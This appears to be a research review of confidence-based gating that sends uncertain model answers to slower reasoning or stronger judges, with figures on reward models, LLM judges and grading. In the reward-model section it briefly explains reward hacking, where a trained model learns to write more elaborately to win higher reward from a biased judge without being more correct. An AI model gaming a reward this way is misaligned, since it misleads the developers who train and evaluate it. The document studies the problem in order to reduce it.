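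The share of errors that a model repeats every time varies with the task. In the workshop paper, the AUROC was 0.96 for the instructions with a rule but only 0.66 for the multiple-choice questions. Ding found that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every run on 28% of the distinct GPQA cases. A few of these questions seem to have faulty answer keys, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

### How a wrong answer can look certain

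The simplest cause is a falsehood the model has learned firmly. If a misconception is common in the training text, the model gives it a high probability, and both the token probabilities and the samples will reflect this. Reasoning often won't help, since writing out steps does not supply a missing fact the way looking it up would.

A question can also resemble a familiar one but differ in a detail. In an old riddle, the question is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of bricks is heavier. If someone changes it to two pounds of feathers, a model trained on many copies of the original may answer in every sample that the two weigh the same. Comparing the weights in a few written steps would probably correct this, so such errors are more likely than false facts to become missed escalations.

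Later training may make both problems worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. More than 68% of one class of their confident errors persisted through ten new samples. Among answers with a probability of at least 95%, agreement between samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for a Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model. The entropy of the model's final layer did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, so some sign of uncertainty remained even where the samples agreed. Tan and colleagues also suspect misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training, but they do not settle on a cause.

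On multiple-choice questions, some of the certainty comes from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. If a model is partly biased toward a letter, repeated samples with the options in a fixed order will agree partly because of that bias. A gate that shuffled the options between samples would probably expose some of these errors as disagreement.

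A model that reasons can also settle on a mistake partway through. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, measured the uncertainty of each token in written reasoning. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and question set, uncertainty in an early portion of the text (the first 128 to 2,048 tokens) predicted a wrong final answer better than uncertainty in the whole text did. They call this *committed failure*, in which the model takes a wrong approach early and the later tokens mostly add noise. In the other nine, which they call *persistent uncertainty*, signs of failure accumulated until the end. A model that commits early can reach the same wrong answer in every sample, in which case a sampling gate would miss the error.

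The evidence for early commitment is modest. The early portion's average advantage was only 0.013 on PR-AUC, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a score picks out failures. Thoria and colleagues also sorted the combinations partly by whether this advantage was positive. They drew 15 samples per question on GPQA from three models, one of which showed committed failure. Agreement between the samples predicted errors much better than the uncertainty within one piece of reasoning, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42. Combining the two added 0.026 to 0.045, though each gain was within the margin of error. Early commitment may well explain some repeated errors, but agreement helped predict errors even for the model that showed committed failure.

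### Whether reasoning makes confidence more reliable

A gate could compute its score after letting the model reason briefly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using eight samples for each of 1,171 problems. Two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For instance, the probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of competition mathematics problems. But reasoning also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

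The errors that remain after reasoning are thus fewer but more uniform. For the smaller model, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with reasoning on, with AUROC falling from 0.95 to 0.92 on the competition mathematics and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four sets. The link between token probability and correctness changed more. When Althoubi combined six signals into a score for whether an answer was right, a high probability for the answer raised the score with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. A gate tuned on direct answers may therefore fail if a developer later lets the fast path reason a little.

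Stated confidence also gives mixed results. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025 and found them generally overconfident. They varied the amount of reasoning for two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only a little and calibration error rose by much more. On questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning level, more reasoning made them more confident, particularly o3-mini.

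Mei and colleagues point out that a model that always states high confidence will seem better calibrated whenever its accuracy rises, so the improvement on GPQA does not show that the models became better at recognizing their mistakes. They also had a model read the earlier reasoning in a fresh session and look for flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. A gate depends more on discrimination than on calibration, and the paper does not measure discrimination.

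*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2026) did measure how well confidence separates the two groups, in models that classify text as safe or unsafe and answers as faithful or unfaithful to a source. Reasoning raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned safety model from 76.9% to 80.6%. But with the threshold set so that the model flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it.

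Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, including the scores of wrong answers. The model initially gave a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools a 9% chance of being unsafe, but the figure rose to 99% as it reasoned about possible scams. A threshold strict enough to exclude such mistakes also excludes most of the unsafe texts. An operator who wants a gate to accept very few errors has the same problem, because some wrong answers score as high as any right answer.

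Questions about Covid research were an exception. Reasoning raised the share of unfaithful answers that QwQ-32B caught there at the 1% setting from 26.6% to 70.6%, since the model already made few false alarms on those questions. Averaging the scores from before and after reasoning worked better overall. Across six question sets, QwQ-32B caught 51.8% without reasoning, 39.2% with it and 58.0% with the average, which also kept the higher accuracy that reasoning gave. Averaging requires running both paths on every question, so it improves the final answer, but a gate that used it would save no computation. Chegini and colleagues also found that stated confidence did much worse at this strict setting and caught nothing on several sets.

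### When a second model or an outside check helps

If a model cannot detect its own repeated errors, something else can check its answers. Tan and colleagues' second probe does this with little extra compute. A *verifier* model reads the question and the first model's answer without generating any text. The probe produces a score from the verifier's activations, and the system averages it with the first model's score. In the table, this raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83, or from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probe was trained on the same question set.

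The gain depended on the verifier. For Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, the AUROC was 0.825 with its own probe alone. Adding Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family, raised it to 0.840. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it slightly more, to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. The researchers attribute the gains to models making different errors. The 70-billion-parameter Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

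Other studies find much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public leaderboards and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. When two Llama models, one based on the other, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when they came from different developers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, pairs of models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

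The 60% and the 9.6% have different denominators. The 60% is a share of only the cases where both models are wrong, mostly on multiple-choice questions, which have so few wrong options that matches are likely even by chance. The 9.6% is a share of all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions the other model gets right, and the questions had open answers. If the first model repeats an error on 100 questions, and a second model gets 40 of them wrong and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those 40, a gate that escalates whenever the two disagree would catch 76 of the errors and miss 24. If a more similar second model got 90 wrong and matched on 97% of them, the gate would miss 87.

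A second model is therefore a better check if it comes from another family, though the benefit is limited because accurate models tend to make the same errors. The results for P(True) suggest that asking the same model to check its own answer helps less. An outside check that doesn't rely on a model's memory can be more independent. A program can redo a calculation or confirm that a JSON list has three items, and for tasks like these a gate doesn't need repeated samples. Retrieving documents can expose a false fact that the model has learned, unless the documents repeat it. Such checks are often unavailable for a page of advice or a judgement about which of two essays is better.

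## Reward models and judges that reason only when unsure

Many *reward models* are built to decide which of two answers is better. Developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a second model then learns to write answers that the reward model rates as better. A reward model's mistake can do more harm than one bad answer from a chatbot, because the second model learns from the mistake.

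Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, show how a verdict enters training. The model in training writes K answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an *advantage*, which is its average lead over the others:

A_i = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ (r_i − r_j), summed over the other answers j,

where r is the reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose one of four answers is better than the other three by 1, and those three are equally good. The best answer has an advantage of 1 and the others have −1/3 each. If the reward model gets a single comparison backwards, the best answer drops to 1/3 and the answer that wrongly beat it rises from −1/3 to 1/3. Training then makes a worse answer more likely because of one wrong verdict.

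Judges that reason make fewer such mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite results on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more impressive style. A leading small reward model had 46.6% accuracy, which is below chance, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had 78.9%. But a training run needs so many verdicts that reasoning about all of them would slow it down too much, which makes a confidence gate attractive.

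### A verdict in one token

In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Hou and colleagues (2026), from Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan, built a reward model with a fast path and a slow path. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The prompt contains a question and two answers, labelled A and B. On the fast path, the model's first token is its verdict. To start the slow path, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the same model reasons before choosing A or B.

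The gate computes two confidence scores from the first token's probabilities. *Intuition confidence* is the margin between the two verdicts:

C_I = | p(A) − p(B) |.

*Token confidence* measures how little probability has leaked to tokens that are not verdicts at all:

C_T = −(1/k) · Σ log p(x), summed over the k most probable tokens x other than A and B.

Wu and colleagues set k to 20. C_T is high when the model gives those 20 tokens very low probabilities, because the logarithms are then large negative numbers, and it falls as the model gives them more probability.

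Under the published rule, the model reasons only if intuition confidence (C_I) and token confidence (C_T) are both below their thresholds, τ_I and τ_T. Each threshold is the average of that score over the training comparisons that the fast path got right. For the 8-billion-parameter model, τ_I was 0.642 and τ_T was 15.108. A C_T of 15.108 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3 in 10 million for each of the 20 tokens, so the score detects very small amounts of probability on these tokens.

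### Requiring both scores to be low

Suppose the model gives A 60% and B 40%, and token confidence, C_T, is 16. The margin of 0.20 is far below its threshold, but C_T is above its own, so the gate accepts A without reasoning. The model is confident that the verdict is A or B but unsure which. That confidence may not mean much, because part of the training directly rewarded the model for putting all its probability on A and B, regardless of which was right.

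A gate that triggers longer reasoning only when both scores are low never catches more errors than one that triggers it when either is low. Suppose there are 100 fixable errors, of which the margin flags 90, token confidence flags 80, and both flag 75. Requiring both scores to be low misses 25 errors, using the margin alone misses 10, and escalating when either score is low misses 5. Escalating on either score also causes more needless escalation. The choice matters less when the scores usually agree. For the larger model, their correlation was 0.68 on RewardBench, a general test of chat, safety and reasoning, but 0.26 on the harder JudgeBench.

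The paper's results do not fit the published rule well. That rule triggers reasoning only when both scores are low, so at equal thresholds it should save at least as many tokens as a gate that uses one score. On RM-Bench, however, the larger model saved 22% of tokens with both scores, 37% with the margin alone and 41% with token confidence alone. Using both scores also kept its accuracy closer to that of always reasoning than using one did. The savings follow this pattern for both models on all three benchmarks, as they would if the gate triggered reasoning when *either* score was low. Wu and colleagues do not state the thresholds for the single-score gates, so different thresholds could also be the cause. If the code does trigger reasoning when either score is low, the published rule would miss more errors than the paper reports.

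### Sixty-four missed escalations

Wu and colleagues count missed escalations directly in the appendix, which is rare in this literature. They ran both paths of the 8-billion-parameter model on all 14,632 comparisons in three benchmarks, and they use the same definition of a missed escalation as this report.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5,970 | 7,962 | 700 | 14,632 |
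| Accepted fast verdicts | 2,768 | 2,860 | 59 | 5,687 |
| Accepted verdicts that were wrong | 68 | 142 | 4 | 214 |
| Fixable errors | 436 | 952 | 135 | 1,523 |
| Fixable errors caught | 418 | 906 | 135 | 1,459 |
| Missed escalations | 18 | 46 | 0 | 64 |
| Capture rate | 95.9% | 95.2% | 100% | 95.8% |

The 64 misses are 4.2% of the fixable errors, 1.1% of the accepted verdicts and 0.44% of all comparisons. The paper reports the capture rate and the 0.44% figure. The accepted verdicts also included 150 errors that reasoning would not have fixed, which brings their total error rate to 3.8%.

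This gate's capture rate was similar to those in the Lewis-Lim experiments, but its scores contributed more to it. The gate escalated 61% of comparisons, and its capture rate was 35 percentage points higher than that of random escalation, compared with 5 to 28 points higher in the earlier experiments. Judging by the fast path's accuracy on each benchmark, about 6,600 of the gate's 8,945 escalations were still unnecessary.

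Of the 64 misses, 46 were on RM-Bench. Accuracy by subject suggests that many of these involved code, where the gated model was 1.3 points less accurate than the same model with reasoning always on. The difference was 0.3 points or less in chat, mathematics and safety.

JudgeBench is the hardest of the three for this model, yet the gate missed no escalations on it, mainly because it accepted only 59 of the 700 verdicts. The scores also helped, since a random gate that accepted 59 verdicts would have missed about 11 of the 135 fixable errors. But 59 is a small sample. If the true rate of missed escalations among accepted verdicts on such questions were 5%, a sample of 59 would still contain none about one time in twenty. Four of the 59 verdicts were wrong on both paths.

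Another table in the paper counts 671 errors fixed by reasoning on RewardBench and 180 on JudgeBench, while the audit counts 436 and 135. The appendix does not explain the differences. The slow path samples its words with some randomness, so a second run would change some verdicts, but a difference of 235 on RewardBench is large for random variation. The share of RewardBench verdicts accepted also varies between tables, from 44.3% to 46.4%, so the tables may come from different runs or versions of the system.

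The larger totals would not overturn the main result. The audit found only 68 wrong accepted verdicts on RewardBench and 4 on JudgeBench. Even if reasoning could have fixed all of them, the capture rate would still be about 90% on RewardBench (of 671) and 98% on JudgeBench (of 180).

Missed escalations are a small part of the problem for a model trained on these verdicts. The gated model's reported accuracy implies roughly 1,630 wrong verdicts over the three benchmarks. Of these, 64 (4%) are missed escalations, and about 1,400 came after the model had reasoned. Better gating could remove the 64, but fixing the rest would require better reasoning or more accurate labels.

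### Accuracy lost at each level of escalation

The effect of each extra escalation is easier to see when the gate is between two separate judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge*, by four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, studies a system in which JEV passes doubtful pairs to GPT-6, run at low reasoning effort. JEV, a commercial product of TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The acknowledgements list funding from the US standards agency NIST and a Carnegie Mellon research centre, and free API credits from OpenAI, but nothing from TypeSafe. OpenAI thus supported a study that uses its own product as the stronger judge, although the main practical finding is that customers can often pay for fewer GPT-6 calls.

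For their final test, the researchers chose two sets of questions on which they expected JEV to be weak. The first has 400 pairs from the PPE benchmark, each with a right and a wrong answer from one model to the same problem. The second has 170 JudgeBench pairs, with answers from a Claude model. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and the gate used the average of the two judgments. The table shows the points of accuracy lost relative to GPT-6 alone.

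| Threshold | PPE: escalated | PPE: points lost | JudgeBench: escalated | JudgeBench: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 10.0 | 0% | 23.8 |
| 0.6 | 12% | 7.8 | 15% | 15.9 |
| 0.7 | 28% | 4.5 | 32% | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 2.3 | 48% | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 58% | 0.3 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 68% | 0.0 | 71% | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 86% | 0.0 | 89% | 0.0 |

On PPE, the gate gained about one pair, net, for every five it escalated, until it was escalating 40% of pairs. Between 40% and 58%, it gained about one for every nine, and the next 37 escalations gained only one in total. Escalating 40% of pairs lost 2.3 points with the gate, compared with about 6 if the pairs had been chosen at random. A threshold of 0.8 was riskier on JudgeBench, where it lost twice as many points as on PPE even though it escalated more pairs.

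The zero for PPE at a threshold of 0.95 is a net figure, and there were at least two missed escalations. The gated system judged one fewer pair correctly than GPT-6 on mathematics and one fewer on instructions about formatting, but two more on general knowledge. JEV's confidence was least useful on the formatting questions, with an AUROC of 0.57.

The researchers ran only two thresholds live, 0.95 for PPE and 0.99 for JudgeBench, and calculated the other rows afterwards from the same verdicts. They chose each threshold using 100 separate labelled pairs from that set. The simplest method is to take the lowest threshold that loses at most two points on the labelled pairs. In simulations with 96 such pairs from a mixture of easier and harder benchmarks, this method lost more than two points on the remaining pairs 44% of the time. The researchers instead required a cautious estimate of the loss,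 the lower end of a 95% confidence bound, to stay within two points. This reduced the failures to 5%, or to 0.6% with a separate threshold for each benchmark. In the live test, this caution led the system to escalate 74% of pairs and save only a quarter of GPT-6's fee.

### Confident errors as a training signal

The stronger judge also makes many of a judge's most confident errors, so those errors are not missed escalations. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had JEV and three inexpensive language models check texts such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. When JEV was confidently wrong, 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent, so sending those cases on would seldom have helped. The pattern is similar with GPT-6, a stronger fallback, when JEV is most confident.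 JEV got about 50 wrong of the 2,332 items to which it gave a confidence of 1, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that the two judges differed in correctness on only two of the 2,332. Some of the shared "errors" are probably mistakes in the benchmarks' labels, which the researchers found often in one of the test sets.

The exception is RM-Bench pairs where the worse answer was written more elaborately. On these pairs, a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would accept 720 of 1,500 JEV verdicts, 57 of them wrong. Its accuracy would be a full percentage point below GPT-6's, so GPT-6 would have corrected at least about 15 of those errors. When the better answer was the more elaborate one, JEV's error rate at the same confidence was 1.5% instead of 7.9%. To match GPT-6 on the misleading pairs, the gate would have to escalate 76% of them.

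This kind of miss is probably worse for training than one would expect from how often it happens. Random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, but errors that consistently favour elaborate writing add up, so the model can learn to earn a higher reward by writing more elaborately without being more correct. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which Xu and colleagues name as one of the main weaknesses of ordinary reward models.

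Their reward model divides its raw preference for one answer by an uncertainty u, which is at least 1 and grows as a comparison becomes less like the training data. If u is above a threshold, their gate sends the comparison to a strong judge, which decides instead. Among the comparisons the reward model still decides, a raw preference of a given size therefore counts most when u is lowest, and does the most damage there if it is wrong. The gate does not use uncertainty that comes only from two answers being close in quality, since people may disagree about those and a stronger judge might not help.

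Xu and colleagues also found that models trained with this gate did better than models trained with the same number of judge calls assigned at random, so it matters which verdicts the strong judge replaces. Their reward model was also less certain, on average, about comparisons from outside its training data. During training, a model's answers can likewise drift away from the ones the developer used to set the threshold, so a miss rate measured once on fixed benchmarks could rise during a long training run.

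## Scoring student conversations, with difficulty judged by people

Benchmarks for reward models record which answer is better, but not how hard each comparison is for a person. Labels for human difficulty let a researcher check whether a gate's confidence drops on the cases that people find hard. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) did this at Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, for models that score students' explanations of their mathematics.

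### The conversations and the annotators

A student solves a high-school algebra or geometry problem and then discusses the reasoning with a chatbot for up to four turns. The scorer reads the conversation and decides whether the student met a given criterion. The 1,200 conversations covered four problems, with one or two criteria each, for a total of 2,100 yes-or-no decisions. Three expert annotators judged every decision, and the majority's view counted as correct. Students met the criterion in 25% of decisions, so a scorer that always answered "not met" would be right 75% of the time. Burleigh therefore used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

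The fast path was a small model (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) with extended reasoning switched off. It wrote a justification of at most 25 words, then its verdict, then the probability, from 0 to 100, that the verdict was correct. The slow path was a larger model from the same developer (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) with reasoning at high effort. Both models in each pair scored all 2,100 decisions, so Burleigh could calculate the results for any threshold afterwards.

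The first measure of human difficulty was disagreement among the three annotators, who were unanimous on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on 213. The second was the time they took to decide. Raw times included breaks, the longest over 24 hours, and some annotators worked faster than others, so Burleigh capped each annotator's times at that person's 95th percentile and expressed them relative to that person's average. The time measure was the median of the three annotators' adjusted times for each decision. Split decisions took longer, but the correlation between the two measures was only 0.32. The median raw time was 4.1 seconds, which seems too short to read a conversation, so annotators may often have read it already for another criterion.

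| | Claude Haiku | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, unanimous decisions | 90.9% | 82.4% | 99.4% |
| Mean confidence, split decisions | 83.3% | 76.9% | 98.0% |
| Correlation of confidence with annotators' time | −0.43 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| AUROC, all decisions | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| AUROC, split decisions | 0.620 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| Distinct confidence values | 13 | 36 | 3 |

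All three models were less confident where people disagreed or took longer, and Haiku's confidence changed the most. Earlier models were worse at adjusting their confidence to difficulty. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the stated confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B changed less with difficulty than people's confidence does. Where the experts were split, even Haiku's confidence score was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because the majority may be wrong when one expert in three disagrees.

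### Three curves of cost against accuracy

For each pair, Burleigh looked for the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. No threshold did this for the Gemini pair, so Burleigh used the one with the highest kappa. The costs with a gate in the next table are calculated from the study's cost per model and escalation counts.

| | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
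| Small model alone: kappa, cost per 1,000 decisions | 0.783, $1.64 | 0.677, $0.30 | 0.740, $0.39 |
| With the gate | 0.802, $2.27 | 0.763, $3.54 | 0.783, $1.09 |
| Large model alone | 0.819, $9.49 | 0.770, $6.88 | 0.810, $5.59 |
| Threshold | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Decisions escalated | 139 (7%) | 990 (47%) | 263 (13%) |

Because Haiku's signal was strong, the Claude gate needed to escalate very few decisions. The 139 it escalated were well chosen, since Haiku's kappa was 0.21 on them and 0.83 on the rest. But the tolerance was easy to meet because Haiku was already within 0.036 of Opus. The gate had to recover only 44% of that difference, and it recovered about half. The remaining loss of 0.017 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the 95% interval extends to a loss of 0.039.

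Flash-Lite's confidence score was nearly constant but still identified some of the right cases. Flash-Lite's kappa was 0.25 on the 263 escalated decisions and 0.83 on the rest, and each extra dollar bought more accuracy than in the other two pairs. The other 1,837 decisions all had a confidence of 99 or 100, which left almost no basis for selecting a few more to escalate. The curve therefore rises steeply from $0.39 to $1.09 and then has no useful point before $5.59, the price of using Gemini Pro for everything.

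GPT-5.4-nano ranked decisions fairly well, but less well than Haiku, and its gate had to recover 78% of a much larger difference in kappa. These are more likely causes of its 47% escalation rate than underconfidence, which is Burleigh's explanation. The model's confidence averaged 82% while its accuracy was 88%, but a uniform shift in the scores does not change which decisions a tuned threshold escalates. Low scores do cause needless escalation when an operator fixes the threshold in advance. The GPT curve has 36 distinct values, so it rises gradually and an operator can choose almost any point on it.

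The choice of small model mattered as much as the gate. Haiku alone had a higher kappa than the GPT pair with or without a gate, and it cost less than half as much as the gated pair. The Gemini pair matched Haiku's kappa at two thirds of the price, despite its poor signal.

Burleigh does not report capture rates. Converting the losses in kappa back to accuracy suggests that the gates got fewer decisions right than the large model, by about 14 for Claude, 6 for GPT and 22 for Gemini. These are net figures, so the number of missed escalations is probably higher.

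### Errors on cases that people find easy

A gate can miss most of a model's errors even if the model is less confident on hard cases. The study's calibration figures imply that split decisions, where the three annotators disagreed, contained at most 80 of Haiku's 174 errors, 88 of GPT-5.4-nano's 248 and 84 of Flash-Lite's 220. More than half of each model's errors were therefore on unanimous decisions. Flash-Lite was wrong on about 39% of split decisions and only 7% of unanimous ones, but there were nearly nine times as many unanimous ones. A gate that escalated all the split decisions and no others would miss every fixable error on the unanimous ones.

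On other tasks, what is hard for people differs much more from what is hard for models. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about images that three people had each answered correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them within three tries, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. The researchers had removed questions that models reliably got right, so these figures exaggerate the typical gap. In the word puzzles in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people found "loll" 83% of the time and models found it 2% of the time. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on the six topics that were hardest for the models. People's accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed near chance at every level.

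Burleigh also warns that the link between confidence and human difficulty may have a shallow cause. Long conversations take annotators longer to judge and contain more signals that could conflict, which might lower a model's confidence even if it doesn't detect the ambiguity that people find difficult. Vocabulary could have a similar effect. Comparing split and unanimous decisions among conversations of similar length could test this. If the difference in confidence disappeared, a gate tuned on these conversations might fail on short but ambiguous ones.

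Many of the hardest cases were also too hard for the larger model, as with Pishehvar and colleagues' math problems. Opus reached a kappa of only 0.47 on the decisions that the Claude gate escalated. In simulations from Bouchard's *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), chains of more than two models lost their advantage once the confidence scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared, even though AUROC stayed the same.

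### Measuring a gate by difficulty band

Burleigh's design needs only a few additions to show where a gate misses errors. Several people first judge each case separately, without seeing any model's answer, and the evaluator records their judgements and times. Before looking at the model's results, the evaluator divides the cases into difficulty bands, such as unanimous and split cases, or thirds by adjusted time. Ideally a different group of experts settles the correct answers, because the people whose judgements define the hard band would give their least reliable labels there.

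Next, the evaluator chooses a threshold on separate data and runs both paths on every case, including those the gate would accept. The evaluator then calculates three figures for each band: the share of cases escalated, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and the capture rate. The following invented numbers show how these figures can differ.

| | Unanimous | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,800 | 200 |
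| Escalated | 180 (10%) | 80 (40%) |
| Wrong accepted answers | 72 of 1,620 (4.4%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
| Fixable errors caught | 30 of 60 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Missed escalations | 30 | 6 |

This gate seems sensible, since it escalates split cases four times as often as unanimous ones. Accepted answers are much less reliable in split cases, but five sixths of the missed escalations are unanimous cases. The overall capture rate of 55% would hide both facts. The counts matter too, because 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true capture rate from about 48% to 85%. When several decisions come from one conversation, the evaluator should also estimate uncertainty by resampling whole conversations, because errors within a conversation may be correlated.

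The difficulty labels have to come from outside the models under test. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, instead estimated the difficulty of students' answers from the errors of 17 models that graded them. On one dataset, the models they examined closely were between 2% and 17% accurate on the hardest fifth of answers. Such bands are useful for comparing graders, but accuracy in the hardest band is low partly because the models' own errors define it, and cases that are easy for people would count as hard if the models got them wrong. Where paying annotators is too expensive, past human results can supply the labels. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, used success rates from mathematics competitions. A program that generates problems of a chosen size can also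 set difficulty levels, though these may not match what people find hard.

### Scores that barely vary

Flash-Lite's nearly constant confidence is common among small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models trivia questions, and on average they gave 92% of their answers a confidence of at least 95%. Larger graders can have the problem too. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters grade students' science answers. About 86% of the models' stated confidences and token probabilities were above 0.8, and the average AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on the dataset and the size of the models. We therefore can't use Haiku's 0.857 to predict how well another grader will do.

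The prompt can be part of the cause. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) had MedGemma, a medical model from Google, identify tissue types in microscope images. It gave the same confidence for 96% of 10,004 images, and the AUROC was 0.499. The researchers had chosen the prompt for classification performance and looked at the confidence only after settling on the prompt. A prompt that required step-by-step reasoning gave an AUROC of about 0.61 to 0.63 on smaller samples, but it had the lowest accuracy of the five prompts they compared.

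Ties also make the evaluation unreliable. If a gate may escalate 15% of cases and 96% have the same score, which ones it escalates depends on something arbitrary, such as their order in the file. Sinhal and colleagues randomly reordered the tied cases in one sample 200 times. The accuracy of accepted answers, averaged over all escalation rates, ranged from 0.328 to 0.386 across those orders. They recommend reporting the expected result over random orders.

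Cacioli proposes rejecting a score before any further analysis if it has fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of cases fall on one side of 0.5. The second rule is too strict for this purpose, because it would reject Haiku's scores, which were nearly all above 0.5 but had the best signal in Burleigh's study. A more useful check is to list the share of cases below each value the model gives. For Flash-Lite, this would show that a threshold can escalate up to about 13% of decisions or nearly all of them, with little in between.

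### A database agent whose checks used up the signal

Steps before the gate can also make a score constant. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) presents QueryProof, an agent that answers business questions by querying a database. A 7-billion-parameter model writes the query, and fixed rules decide whether to answer, ask for clarification or decline. Other rules check the query for problems such as unknown tables before it runs, then check that the result isn't empty and that the required filters were applied.

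Lee first computed confidence from a hand-weighted combination of the agent's own observations, including these checks. Answers that failed a check never reached the gate, so most answers that reached it had the same score. Even so, 14 of 86 were wrong in development and 8 of 24 in validation. The checks had already removed the errors they could detect, so their results contained almost no information about the rest.

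The replacement was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which used the number of table joins, the length of the query, the number of repair attempts and the number of unresolved problems. The number of unresolved problems had no influence because it was always zero for answers that reached the gate. On the final test, QueryProof returned 37 answers, 13 of them wrong. To compare the two scores, Lee accepted answers one by one, from most to least confident, and averaged the error rate among accepted answers across all the steps. The average was 0.436 for the replacement and 0.164 for the old score, while a random order would give about 0.35. If many of the old scores were still tied, some of their advantage may come from the order of the ties.

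The replacement failed because Lee had fitted it only to answerable questions, and all 13 errors were answers to questions that were ambiguous or that the database could not answer. A long query with many joins is a sign of a hard calculation but has little to do with whether the question makes sense.

The gate either withheld low-confidence answers or passed them to a larger model. In validation, its threshold had worked slightly better than no gate, but on the 80 test tasks QueryProof handled 43 correctly with the gate and 45 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gate eliminated two wrong figures, but the agent declined 12 answerable questions with it, up from 8 without it. The agent answered 13 ambiguous or unanswerable questions with or without the gate. Escalating them might not have helped, since a 32-billion-parameter model prompted directly answered all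 16 of the ambiguous test questions and 13 of the 16 unanswerable ones.

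## A gate with a guaranteed error rate, tested by task and difficulty

Reversals like the one with QueryProof's threshold are common, because a threshold fitted to one set of labelled questions also fits that set's random quirks. An operator who lets a model act on its fast answers may want firmer assurance about future questions. *ThinkJev*, by three researchers at the Chinese company Fujian Bosssoft, chooses the threshold with a statistical test meant to keep the error rate of accepted answers below the operator's target.

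The system uses one model for both paths. Each question has 2 to 16 options labelled by letter. On the fast path, the system reads the model's probability for each letter without any reasoning. On the slow path, the model first reasons for up to 4,096 tokens, and the system then reads the same probabilities. The confidence score is the probability of the top option, averaged over prompts that list the options in rotated order. Rotation matters because, with Qwen3.5-27B, at least one rotation changed the fast answer on 37.5% of questions. On the smallest model, a fast answer takes about a third of a second and a reasoned one typically takes 30 seconds.

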